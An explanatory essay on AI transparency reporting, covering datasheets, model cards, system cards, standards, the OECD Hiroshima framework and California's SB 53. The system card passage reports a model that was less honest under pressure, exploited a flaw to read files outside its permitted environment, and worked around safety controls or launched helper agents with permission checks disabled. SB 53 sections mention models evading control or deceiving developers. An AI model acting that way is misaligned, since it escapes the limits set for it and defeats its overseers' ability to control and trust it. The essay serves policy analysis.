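# AI disclosure standards and trustworthy AI: what transparency reporting can and cannot deliver

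## What AI disclosure is and how it is supposed to work

AI disclosure means giving people outside a company information about the AI systems it builds or uses and about its own conduct. The information can cover a model's test results, its training data, the precautions its maker takes, or accidents after release. Some companies publish it voluntarily, and others do so because a law in the European Union, California or elsewhere requires it.

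Governments used disclosure as a regulatory tool long before AI. The US Congress required accurate labels on food in 1906 and, after the stock market crash of 1929, made companies that sold shares to the public reveal their earnings and liabilities. Nutrition labels and factory-by-factory pollution reports came later. Weil, Graham and Fung, who named this approach "targeted transparency", write in *Targeting Transparency* that governments compel disclosure to achieve a specific objective when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical.

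### Disclosure, explainability and openness

*Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compared seven standards, guidelines and laws, including the EU's AI Act, and found no common definition of transparency. The documents differed on which facts a company should supply and who should receive them.

People sometimes confuse disclosure with explainability, which concerns how a model arrived at a particular output. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that transparency covers what happened in a system, explainability covers how it reached a decision, and interpretability covers why it did so and what the result means for the user. A program that reads medical scans explains an output when it highlights the tissue behind its warning. A published table of how many tumours the program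 misses is a disclosure, which the developer can compile without understanding how the program works internally.

Openness is also different from transparency, though Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that people often conflate the two. A developer that releases a model openly lets anyone download its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model more deeply than a closed one, but its developer may still disclose nothing about the training data or safety tests, while the developer of a closed model may publish a good deal about both.

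### Foundation models, evaluations and thresholds

Much recent rule-making concerns foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and other companies adapt to many tasks. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, for instance whether it can find software flaws that an attacker could exploit.

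Lawmakers also need a way to decide which developers a rule covers, and they have mostly counted the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for stricter duties at 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, used 10²⁶, ten times as many. Developers can estimate this figure before training begins, while evaluation results come only after training and effects on the public appear later still. But computation measures expense and is only a proxy for danger. Bommasani and colleagues regard such thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and want lawmakers to be able to revise or replace them.

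### What companies can disclose, and to whom

| Subject | Typical contents | Who has most use for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Intended uses, test results, known limits | Customers, outside experts |
| Training data | Sources, methods of collection, presence of personal or copyrighted material | Rights holders, researchers, regulators |
| Safety practices | Risks the company tests for, precautions, security of the weights | Regulators, vetted assessors, the public |
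| Incidents | Harms and malfunctions after release | Regulators, other developers, users |
| The fact that AI is in use | A notice to the person dealing with it | That person |

Developers often publish information about a model in a model card, which is a short structured document, or a system card, which is a longer report on safety and capabilities that leading developers release with a new model. A notice that AI is in use may be a single sentence. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of chatbots and similar systems since 2 August 2026 to make sure users know they are dealing with AI.

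Some disclosures should be confidential. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), proposes that companies share some information publicly and give sensitive material only to groups that can protect it, including government. For example, people who can repair a security flaw need to hear about it before people who might exploit it. Even so, Bommasani and colleagues think policy should often prioritize public disclosure. Citizens, journalists and academics are frequently the first to notice technological harms, and governments have limited staff to look for them. Confidential reporting protects secrets, but it makes the public rely on the diligence of whoever receives the report.

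### Trust and trustworthiness

Advocates often say that disclosure builds trust. Trust is an attitude people have towards a system or company, and it may be misplaced. A system or company is trustworthy if it does what it should. People can trust a poor product because its report is polished, or distrust a sound one. For this reason, the philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that the goal should be well-placed trust, rather than simply more trust.

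NIST counts transparency among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, along with reliability, safety, security, privacy and fairness. It notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that outsiders struggle to tell whether an opaque one is. On this view, disclosure provides evidence of trustworthiness. It can also make AI more trustworthy, but only if companies change their behavior because of it, which requires further steps after publication.

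### The action cycle

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, describe disclosure as a six-part "action cycle". A law compels an organisation to disclose, and new information reaches the public. Users take it into account and act differently. The organisation notices the change in their behaviour and responds.

A favourite example of disclosure is restaurant hygiene grading. From the late 1990s, Los Angeles County made restaurants display a grade of A, B or C in the window, where diners saw it when choosing where to eat. Early research found that restaurants with high grades took in more money and those with a C took in less, that kitchens became cleaner, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. Officials did not have to order restaurants to change their methods. That freedom is also the weakness of the approach. A safety standard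 or a tax gives a company a clear signal, but with disclosure the signal depends on how customers respond, and both customers and companies remain free to do nothing.

A policy can also change behaviour without achieving its purpose. In *From Food to Finance*, Fung, Graham and colleagues (2005) describe such a policy as having effects without being effective. Congress mandated nutrition labels in 1990 to reduce heart disease, cancer and other chronic illness. The researchers point out that many shoppers wanted to lose weight, so they cut calories but often did not reduce their saturated fat intake.

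The 2004 paper largely assumes that the information is accurate. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, give more weight to enforcement and conclude that targeted transparency policies do not work without it. They list it as one of five design features these policies share, along with a specific purpose, named disclosers, a defined scope and a fixed format. Enforcement matters a great deal for AI because developers commonly test their own models and write their own reports, whereas in Los Angeles a public inspector scored the kitchen. The chain for AI therefore needs to include checks and penalties, which the action cycle leaves implicit. A rule specifies the information, the company produces it, someone can check it, and a false statement carries a penalty. An audience reads the information and acts on it, and the company changes its conduct because it expects all this to happen.

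### An invented case: the hospital and the triage model

Suppose a hospital wants software that reads the notes staff take when patients arrive and sorts the patients by urgency. Two companies offer a model, and each publishes the share of true emergencies that its model marks as non-urgent. The first company reports 2% and the second 5%. At those rates, in a hospital that sees 1,000 true emergencies a year, the first model would miss 20 and the second 50.

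The comparison is meaningful only if the rule specifies how companies measure and report errors. A model that marks everyone as urgent misses no emergencies but is useless, so the rule must also require companies to report the rate of false alarms. It must define an emergency and specify which patients the companies test on. NIST advises that accuracy figures always come with clearly defined and realistic test sets. Without that, the 2% might come from a quiet suburban clinic and the 5% from a city trauma centre, and the second model could well be the better one. Loose definitions caused a similar problem in US pollution reporting, which let companies choose among estimating techniques. Fung and colleagues note that a change of technique sometimes produced a sudden fall in reported pollution with no matching fall in actual pollution.

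Next the companies have to produce the figures, which they may never have measured. Doing so can be useful in itself. Pollution reporting made many manufacturers add up their toxic releases for the first time, and *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) similarly argues that having to reveal information about automated decisions gives organisations a reason to understand and validate their own systems. The figures also go out of date. If a company updates its model in June, the rate it measured in March is for a version the hospital is no longer buying.

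The third step is checking. A large hospital could run both models on last year's records, where it already knows which patients were seriously ill. A small one would probably need an outside assessor. Neither would find it easy, because a patient whom the model wrongly sends home may go to another hospital, and nobody connects the two visits. US state schemes that tried to make hospitals disclose medical errors had much the same problem. Fung and colleagues explain that errors usually happen with few people present, and that patients, nurses and even doctors may be unaware of them.

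The penalty must then be large enough to deter lying. If a false figure would earn a company a gain *G*, and it faces a penalty *F* with probability *p* of being caught, lying is profitable whenever *G* is greater than *p* × *F*. For a gain of $2 million and a one-in-ten chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $20 million. Fines therefore need to be much higher when checking is weak, and legislators do not always set them that high. The pollution law set a fine of $25,000 per violation and had no systematic audit of the data.

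Someone at the hospital then has to use the number. Fung and colleagues find that people act on new information when it has value for their goals, fits the way they already make decisions, and is comprehensible to them. The two models' rates meet all three conditions if the purchasing committee finds them in the bid documents, in terms its doctors understand. They do not if the hospital's record-keeping software works with only one of the models, because the committee then has no real choice to make. *Update Opacity* (2026) argues that frontline users need concise information within their workflow, and it treats information overload as a failure in its own right. A nurse at the front desk, for example, might need a brief alert that the new version handles chest pain less reliably.

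Finally, the second company loses the contract and improves its model. It can do so only if it learns that it lost because of the missed emergencies and not the price. It may also act before any hospital has chosen. Fung and colleagues report that manufacturers similarly promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures were published. But the company could also lower its rate of missed emergencies by marking many more patients as urgent, which would lengthen the queue and might make the sickest patients wait longer than before.

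Disclosure works only if all six links in the chain hold. If each link held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 26% of the time. The real probabilities are unknown, but *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies failures at the specification, enforcement and outcome stages of rules on training data.

### Three aims that need different disclosures

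The hospital needs only a few figures to choose between sellers, provided every seller measures them the same way. NTIA observes that when companies choose the form of their own disclosures, readers have difficulty comparing them and can't tell whether a missing detail reflects the system or a decision to hide something.

A researcher who doubts the 2% figure will want far more information, including the test method, results for different groups of patients, examples of the failures, and probably access to the model. The purchasing committee would have no use for most of this. NTIA suggests publishing information at several levels of detail so that each audience can find what it needs.

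Lawmakers have a third need, to see a whole industry. One seller's error rate is of little use to a legislature, which would want to know how many hospitals use such models, how the rates compare across all of them and what accidents have followed. The California report gives the fullest statement of this aim. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned it in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. Bommasani and colleagues start from what an international panel of scientists called the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on thin evidence, may impose measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait, it may be too late. Disclosure eases the dilemma by producing evidence sooner. The report names three uses a government has for that evidence: buying AI with due care, designing policy, and directing scarce enforcement staff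 to the right places.

The report's guiding idea is "trust but verify". Developers know more about their models than anyone else does, so policy should draw on their expertise, and outsiders should then test what they say. The case for outside testing rests largely on history. Tobacco companies publicly stressed doubt about the harm of smoking while their own research confirmed it, and oil companies did much the same with their climate projections. Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to attribute those motives to AI companies. They also argue that even honest developers need outside assessment, because a company can disclose only what it knows, and developers do not fully understand the risks of their own models.

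Some critics fear that disclosure will expose trade secrets and security weaknesses or slow innovation. Others expect "transparency washing", in which companies publish a great deal and change nothing. The report argues against the first objection that industry norms are still so immature that companies could reveal much more with little downside, but it offers no measurements to support this judgement. To address the second, it recommends making disclosures public so that journalists, researchers and governments can act on them, and planning in advance how officials will use the information. California passed a disclosure law for frontier developers later in 2025.

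## What documentation formats and reporting standards ask for

Companies can use existing formats to disclose information about their AI. In 2018 researchers proposed two that became influential, datasheets for training data and model cards for finished models. Leading developers later expanded the model card into the much longer system card. Standards bodies have added a shared vocabulary and a grading scale, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has added a questionnaire. All of these began as voluntary, so their value depends on what they cover and how fully companies respond.

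### Datasheets for datasets

Faults in a dataset tend to reappear in models trained on it. As a remedy, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) adapts a practice from electronics, where manufacturers supply even the simplest component with a sheet of its operating characteristics and test results. The paper sets out questions in seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset.

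The questions on motivation cover why the creators made the dataset and who paid for it. Those on composition cover what each record represents, whether the records are a representative sample of something larger, what errors they contain and whether a reader could identify individuals from them. The questions on collection cover how the creators obtained the data, how much they paid the people who gathered it, and whether the people it describes knew about the collection, consented and can withdraw. The remaining questions cover preprocessing, including whether the creators kept the raw data, and the dataset's uses, distribution and maintenance. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) concludes that these questions already elicit some of what a security team needs, and that a few additions would supply the rest.

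Datasheets are meant to inform people who might use the data and to make its creators think. A hospital considering buying a triage model, for example, would want to know that all the training records came from a single suburban clinic. Gebru and colleagues want creators to read every question before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans. They oppose automating the answers because that would remove the reflection, and they worded the questions to discourage a plain yes or no. A datasheet is still the creators' own account, and Gebru and colleagues state that it is not proof of what the dataset contains.

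### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document of one or two pages, with nine sections, to accompany a model.

| Section | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect results |
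| Metrics | The error rates reported, the reasons for choosing them, decision thresholds |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets and the reasons for choosing them |
| Training data | The same detail if possible, otherwise a basic breakdown |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, effects on health or safety, risks, precautions |
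| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing, advice to users |

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards. One is for a program that detects smiles in photographs, intended for uses such as finding cheerful pictures in an album and unsuitable for judging emotion. When the program labelled older men as smiling, it was wrong much more often than when it labelled other groups as smiling. The card also includes a caveat that the results do not cover race or skin type, which other researchers had linked to errors in similar software.

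The second card was for a program that scores online comments for abuse. The original version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version treated them more evenly. A card written for the original would have misled anyone using the later version, which is why Mitchell and colleagues want a new card with every release. The sample card also shows that a developer can fill in every section and still leave out a lot. Its training data entry begins with the word "proprietary" and then briefly describes the sources.

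### Results by group

The most distinctive request in a model card is for separate results for different groups of people. Suppose a developer reports that a model is 95% accurate. Nine-tenths of its users belong to group A, for whom it is right 96.7% of the time, and the rest belong to group B, for whom it is right 80% of the time. The overall figure is still correct:

0.9 × 96.7% + 0.1 × 80% = 95.03%

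Among 10,000 users, the model fails 297 of the 9,000 people in group A and 200 of the 1,000 in group B. Someone in group B is about six times as likely to get a wrong answer, and a tenth of the users get 40% of the errors. The overall accuracy figure also gives the developer little reason to fix this, because raising group B's accuracy from 80% to 90% would add one percentage point to it, slightly less than raising group A's from 96.7% to 98%.

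Breaking results down by one characteristic at a time can also hide differences between subgroups. If a model is 80% accurate for white men and Black women and 100% accurate for white women and Black men, and the four groups are the same size, it scores 90% for men, women, white people and Black people. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the point with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that because the company hired women and hired Black people, it could not be discriminating against Black women. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black workers were men in its factories.

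Finer breakdowns need more data. A test on 1,000 people might include only 100 from one group, and a measured accuracy of 80% for that group would have a margin of error of about eight points. Mitchell and colleagues ask for confidence intervals for this reason. Developers also need to know who belongs to which group, and that information may be sensitive or disputed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend labels that people chose for themselves, or labels clearly marked as someone else's perception.

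These formats do not protect readers from a dishonest developer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's accuracy depends on its creator's integrity, and they doubted that cards would soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones. They recommended outside audits in addition to cards.

### How developers fill in model cards

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, adopted the format and published guidelines for it. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. About 43% (32,111) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

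| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they built a model and left out how well it worked. Liang and colleagues detected results in 26.9% of evaluation sections, which comes to only about 4% of all model cards, and the figures tended to be averages over a whole test set. In the environmental impact sections, software had apparently generated 85% of the entries from a template.

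The researchers also tested whether better cards affect downloads. They chose 42 popular models with no card, or one of at most 100 words, and a Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote a detailed card for each, which took about 40 minutes per model. They measured how average weekly downloads changed from the three weeks before to the three weeks after, then subtracted the change for 92 similar models they had left alone, to remove any general rise or fall in downloads.

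In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29%, with a confidence interval from about 11% to 48%, and the comparison group showed no significant change. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but they uploaded the two batches only a week apart, and Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both. The experiment is better read as one null result and one positive result from small samples. It also measured popularity, and a longer card might attract users without helping them pick a more suitable model.

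These figures date from before ChatGPT, and documentation has since become more common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of the models on Hugging Face, more than 1.2 million cards with a median length of 238 words. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found cards for all but two of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. Of these, 75% had fields specifically about safety, but the safety information was often buried in a general description of the model.

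The imbalance between technical detail and warnings also persists. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, while roughly 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses and about 20% mentioned interpretability. The 90% figure is not directly comparable with the 15% that had an evaluation section in 2022, because the samples and counting methods differ.

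A much larger study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), scored 97,940 automatically generated inventories of the information that developers provide with their models. The required fields were always complete, but model-card documentation was among the main gaps.

### A system card from September 2026

A page or two may be enough to document a smile detector, but foundation models can write software, give medical information and operate a computer, so documents about them have grown longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, has more than 200 pages. Both names refer to the same model, which Anthropic offers to the public as Fable 5.1, with safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos 5.1 for people and organisations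 it has vetted.

| Part | Pages | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | Training data, crowd workers, approach to testing |
| Catastrophic risks | 31 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, loss of control |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | Ability to find and exploit software flaws, strength of safeguards |
| Harmful requests | 18 | Child safety, mental health, political and social bias |
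| Agents | 13 | Misuse of models that act on a computer, resistance to planted instructions |
| Alignment | 49 | Deception, rule-breaking, honesty, ability to evade monitoring |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
| Capabilities | 40 | Scores in coding, science, professional work and other languages |

The longest part covers alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic reports many unfavorable findings here. It raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It describes the model as less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. During outside testing, the model exploited a flaw to read files beyond its permitted environment. The model worked around safety controls or started helper agents with permission checks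 turned off in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored internally.

The company also decides what its results mean. In a simulated propaganda campaign, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test appeared to be so easy that it could not distinguish between strong models. Those reasons are sensible, but Anthropic set the threshold, ran the test and interpreted the score. It also conducted most of the other evaluations in-house, with exceptions including tests by the research organisation METR, whose findings on automated AI research agreed with Anthropic's.

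A 200-page card can contain less about training than a conscientious two-page one. Anthropic's account of its training data takes up less than a page. It lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, explains how Anthropic's web crawler respects website owners' instructions, and gives a cutoff date of June 2026. Anthropic names no individual dataset here and gives no quantities. It commits to "fair and ethical compensation" for crowd workers without giving a figure, whereas the datasheet format calls for the amount they earned. *Behold Mythos!*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI on the preceding Fable 5 and Mythos 5, listed the number of parameters, the architecture, and the training data and methods as undisclosed.

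Anthropic's cards at least have a fairly stable layout. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 opens with the same sequence of topics as the card released three weeks earlier. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz worked through November's card under nearly the same section numbers, concentrating on what was new. A regular reader can therefore follow one company's models over time. Comparing companies is harder, since each designs its own card and chooses many of its own tests. Scores such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index avoid this problem by using one list of items for every company.

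System cards can also change after publication. OpenAI released its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised the alignment section six days later. The revision clarified which evaluations OpenAI had constructed after training, and added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI dated and described the changes in a log. Without the log, people who had read the first version would have had no easy way to know that OpenAI had added caveats.

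### ISO/IEC 12792 and IEEE 7001

Documents are hard to compare when companies use the same words for different things. The international standard ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), addresses this by defining items of information about an AI system and relating them to the needs of different audiences. arc42's *ISO/IEC 12792*, a short guide for software designers, recommends the standard to teams deciding what to tell each audience about a model, its data, its governance or its use. The standard applies to any organisation and any use of AI, and costs 181 Swiss francs.

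A company that follows this taxonomy can show that it has used defined terms and tailored its information to its readers. Following the taxonomy would not show that the model is accurate or safe, or that the information is true.

IEEE 7001, a standard from a professional association of engineers, grades the transparency of autonomous systems, including robots and software that makes or recommends decisions, from 0 to 5. It has separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts. On the scale for users, level 1 requires a manual explaining how the system works, and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, the user can ask why the system has just done something, and at level 4, what it would do in a hypothetical situation. A level 5 system explains its behavior continuously and adapts to what the user needs to know.

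Much of what IEEE 7001 covers is explainability rather than disclosure. If a triage model reaches level 3 for users, a nurse could ask why it had marked a patient as non-urgent, but an accident investigator might still have no usable record. A claim to meet IEEE 7001 therefore means little unless it includes the level reached for each audience, and even a high level is not evidence that the system is safe.

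### The Hiroshima questionnaire

ISO and IEEE let companies decide whether to publish anything. The OECD collects developers' answers and puts them online through a reporting framework it launched in February 2025. The framework covers a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, produced by the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large advanced economies began in 2023. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that promised to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven of the 13 were Japanese and six American.

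According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the questionnaire covers seven subjects:

- how the organisation identifies risks
- information security
- transparency
- governance
- ways of showing whether content is authentic
- research on AI safety
- work to advance human and global interests

These questions concern an organisation's practices, so the answers complement a model card, which describes one product. The OECD publishes each participant's responses in full under the participant's name. It warns that taking part is voluntary and does not amount to compliance with any other framework. It does not endorse or certify participants.

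OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports, and the first round later reached 25, according to OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD analysed the questionnaire answers that September and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). These included adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and tools that themselves use AI. Because the answers are companies' own accounts, they can establish that a company reports adversarial testing but not how good the testing is.

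According to a summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university, participants said reporting had clarified who was responsible for what inside their organisations, but some had marked questions "not applicable" because the subject lay outside their role. They wanted examples and tighter guidance on the open-ended questions, and more structure so that readers could compare reports. The EU's documentation form for general-purpose models, by contrast, has fixed fields.

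The OECD launched a second version of the framework in June 2026. It is open to organisations that develop, supply or use advanced AI, and the OECD (2026) says the streamlined process should especially help small and medium-sized firms. The OECD invites participants to update their reports every year and set 1 September 2026 as the cutoff for its next analysis. Its page on the framework gives a count of 25 reports for the first round but no figure for the second.

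## What the law requires companies to disclose about AI

Since 2025, laws in Europe, the United States and Asia have made some AI disclosure compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since copied most of it. SB 53 covers few companies and only extreme risks, and each company writes the safety standard that the state enforces against it. The EU's AI Act covers many more models, but companies give most of the detail only to regulators and business customers.

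### Who and what SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

California's SB 53 places most of its duties on large developers, according to AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A start-up with revenue of $50 million that trained a model above the threshold would have to publish a basic report at release, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not need a safety framework. A hospital that buys a model is not a frontier developer, nor is a software firm that adapts one with a little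 extra training.

The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A frontier model must be at foreseeable risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
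- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- it evades the control of its developer or user

If a hospital's triage model wrongly sent home 60 seriously ill patients over a year and all of them died, the deaths would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53, because they would be separate incidents and none would fit the law's three descriptions. The law also doesn't cover bias or breaches of privacy. It seems to exclude cyberattacks that a criminal directs closely with a model's help, because the definition covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight.

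The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future. Starting in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

### A safety standard the company writes itself

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

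1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. taking precautions based on the results of its assessments
4. reviewing those assessments and precautions before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
5. using third parties to assess risks and precautions
6. updating the framework
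7. securing unreleased model weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
10. managing risks from its own use of its models, including a model that gets round oversight

SB 53 specifies the topics a developer's disclosures must cover but lets the developer decide the substance. It does not set a level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model, or require models to pass any specific test.

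Suppose one developer commits in its framework to having an outside laboratory test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, while another commits only to consulting outside experts when it considers this useful. If both release a model without outside testing, the first has broken its own framework and could face a penalty, while the second has probably complied. The developer that promised more therefore faces the greater legal risk, which gives company lawyers a reason to draft frameworks loosely.

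Publication gives companies a reason to write stronger frameworks, because customers, journalists and competitors can all see a weak one. The legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 requires them to continue, and lets the Attorney General enforce a promise that a company could previously have dropped quietly.

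Supporters see the flexibility as a strength. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues credit the law's "trust but verify" approach, taken from the California report, with combining flexibility and independent accountability. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than the vetoed SB 1047. Whether this approach is enough depends heavily on checking what companies disclose, and SB 53 itself provides for little checking.

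SB 53 also lets a company rewrite its framework without anyone's permission. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material modification, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that drops a testing commitment on 1 March has until 31 March to publish the change, and might release a model before doing so. The law does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification.

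### The report at release

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report gives:

- the developer's website and a way to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

None of this concerns how well the model works, and a small developer could fit it on half a page.

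Large developers must also disclose summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their frameworks. A developer that used no third-party evaluators can comply by saying so.

A company may include all of this in a model card or system card, so a long system card like Anthropic's can serve as the required report. But SB 53 does not require much of what Mitchell and colleagues wanted in a model card, such as error rates, separate results for different groups of people, or a description of the training data. A buyer choosing a triage model would learn little from a report that contained only what the law requires.

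### What goes only to the state

A company can use its best model internally for months before offering it to anyone else. California's SB 53 requires a public report when a developer deploys a model. It defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, and excludes sharing it mainly for development or evaluation. A model that stays inside the company therefore never triggers a public report. Instead, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" the developer specifies. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

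Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to model weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

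Only the fourth covers incidents in which nobody is harmed. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights but nobody had yet been harmed, this law would not require the developer to report the theft.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The ordinary report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident arose from internal use. Members of the public can also file reports. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

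From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report of anonymised and aggregated information, which is all the public will see. Because the law covers so few companies, the office may have to leave out a good deal to keep them anonymous.

Employees can supply information that their employer would rather withhold. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or has broken the law. The company may not retaliate against them for reporting this to the Attorney General or a federal authority, or use a contract to stop them. A large developer must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported the problem. These protections could matter a great deal for internal use, where hardly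 anyone else could know that a summary was misleading. They don't cover staff without the relevant responsibilities, but other state whistleblower laws still do.

### Redactions, false statements and penalties

Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The law contains no procedure for an official to approve the redactions or routinely inspect the original.

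The law also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The defence would usually cover an honest mistake in a difficult evaluation, but not a sincere belief with no reasonable basis.

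The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in more than that in an average day. Under the earlier formula, a $1 million fine would not outweigh a $2 million gain from a false statement, even if the state were certain to catch it. The company could lose more than $1 million, however, because a court might find several violations and a lawsuit would hurt its reputation.

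The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law but would not face this fine.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The final version is much closer to SB 53 than the text it replaced, with the same definition of catastrophic risk, thresholds and ten subjects for a framework.

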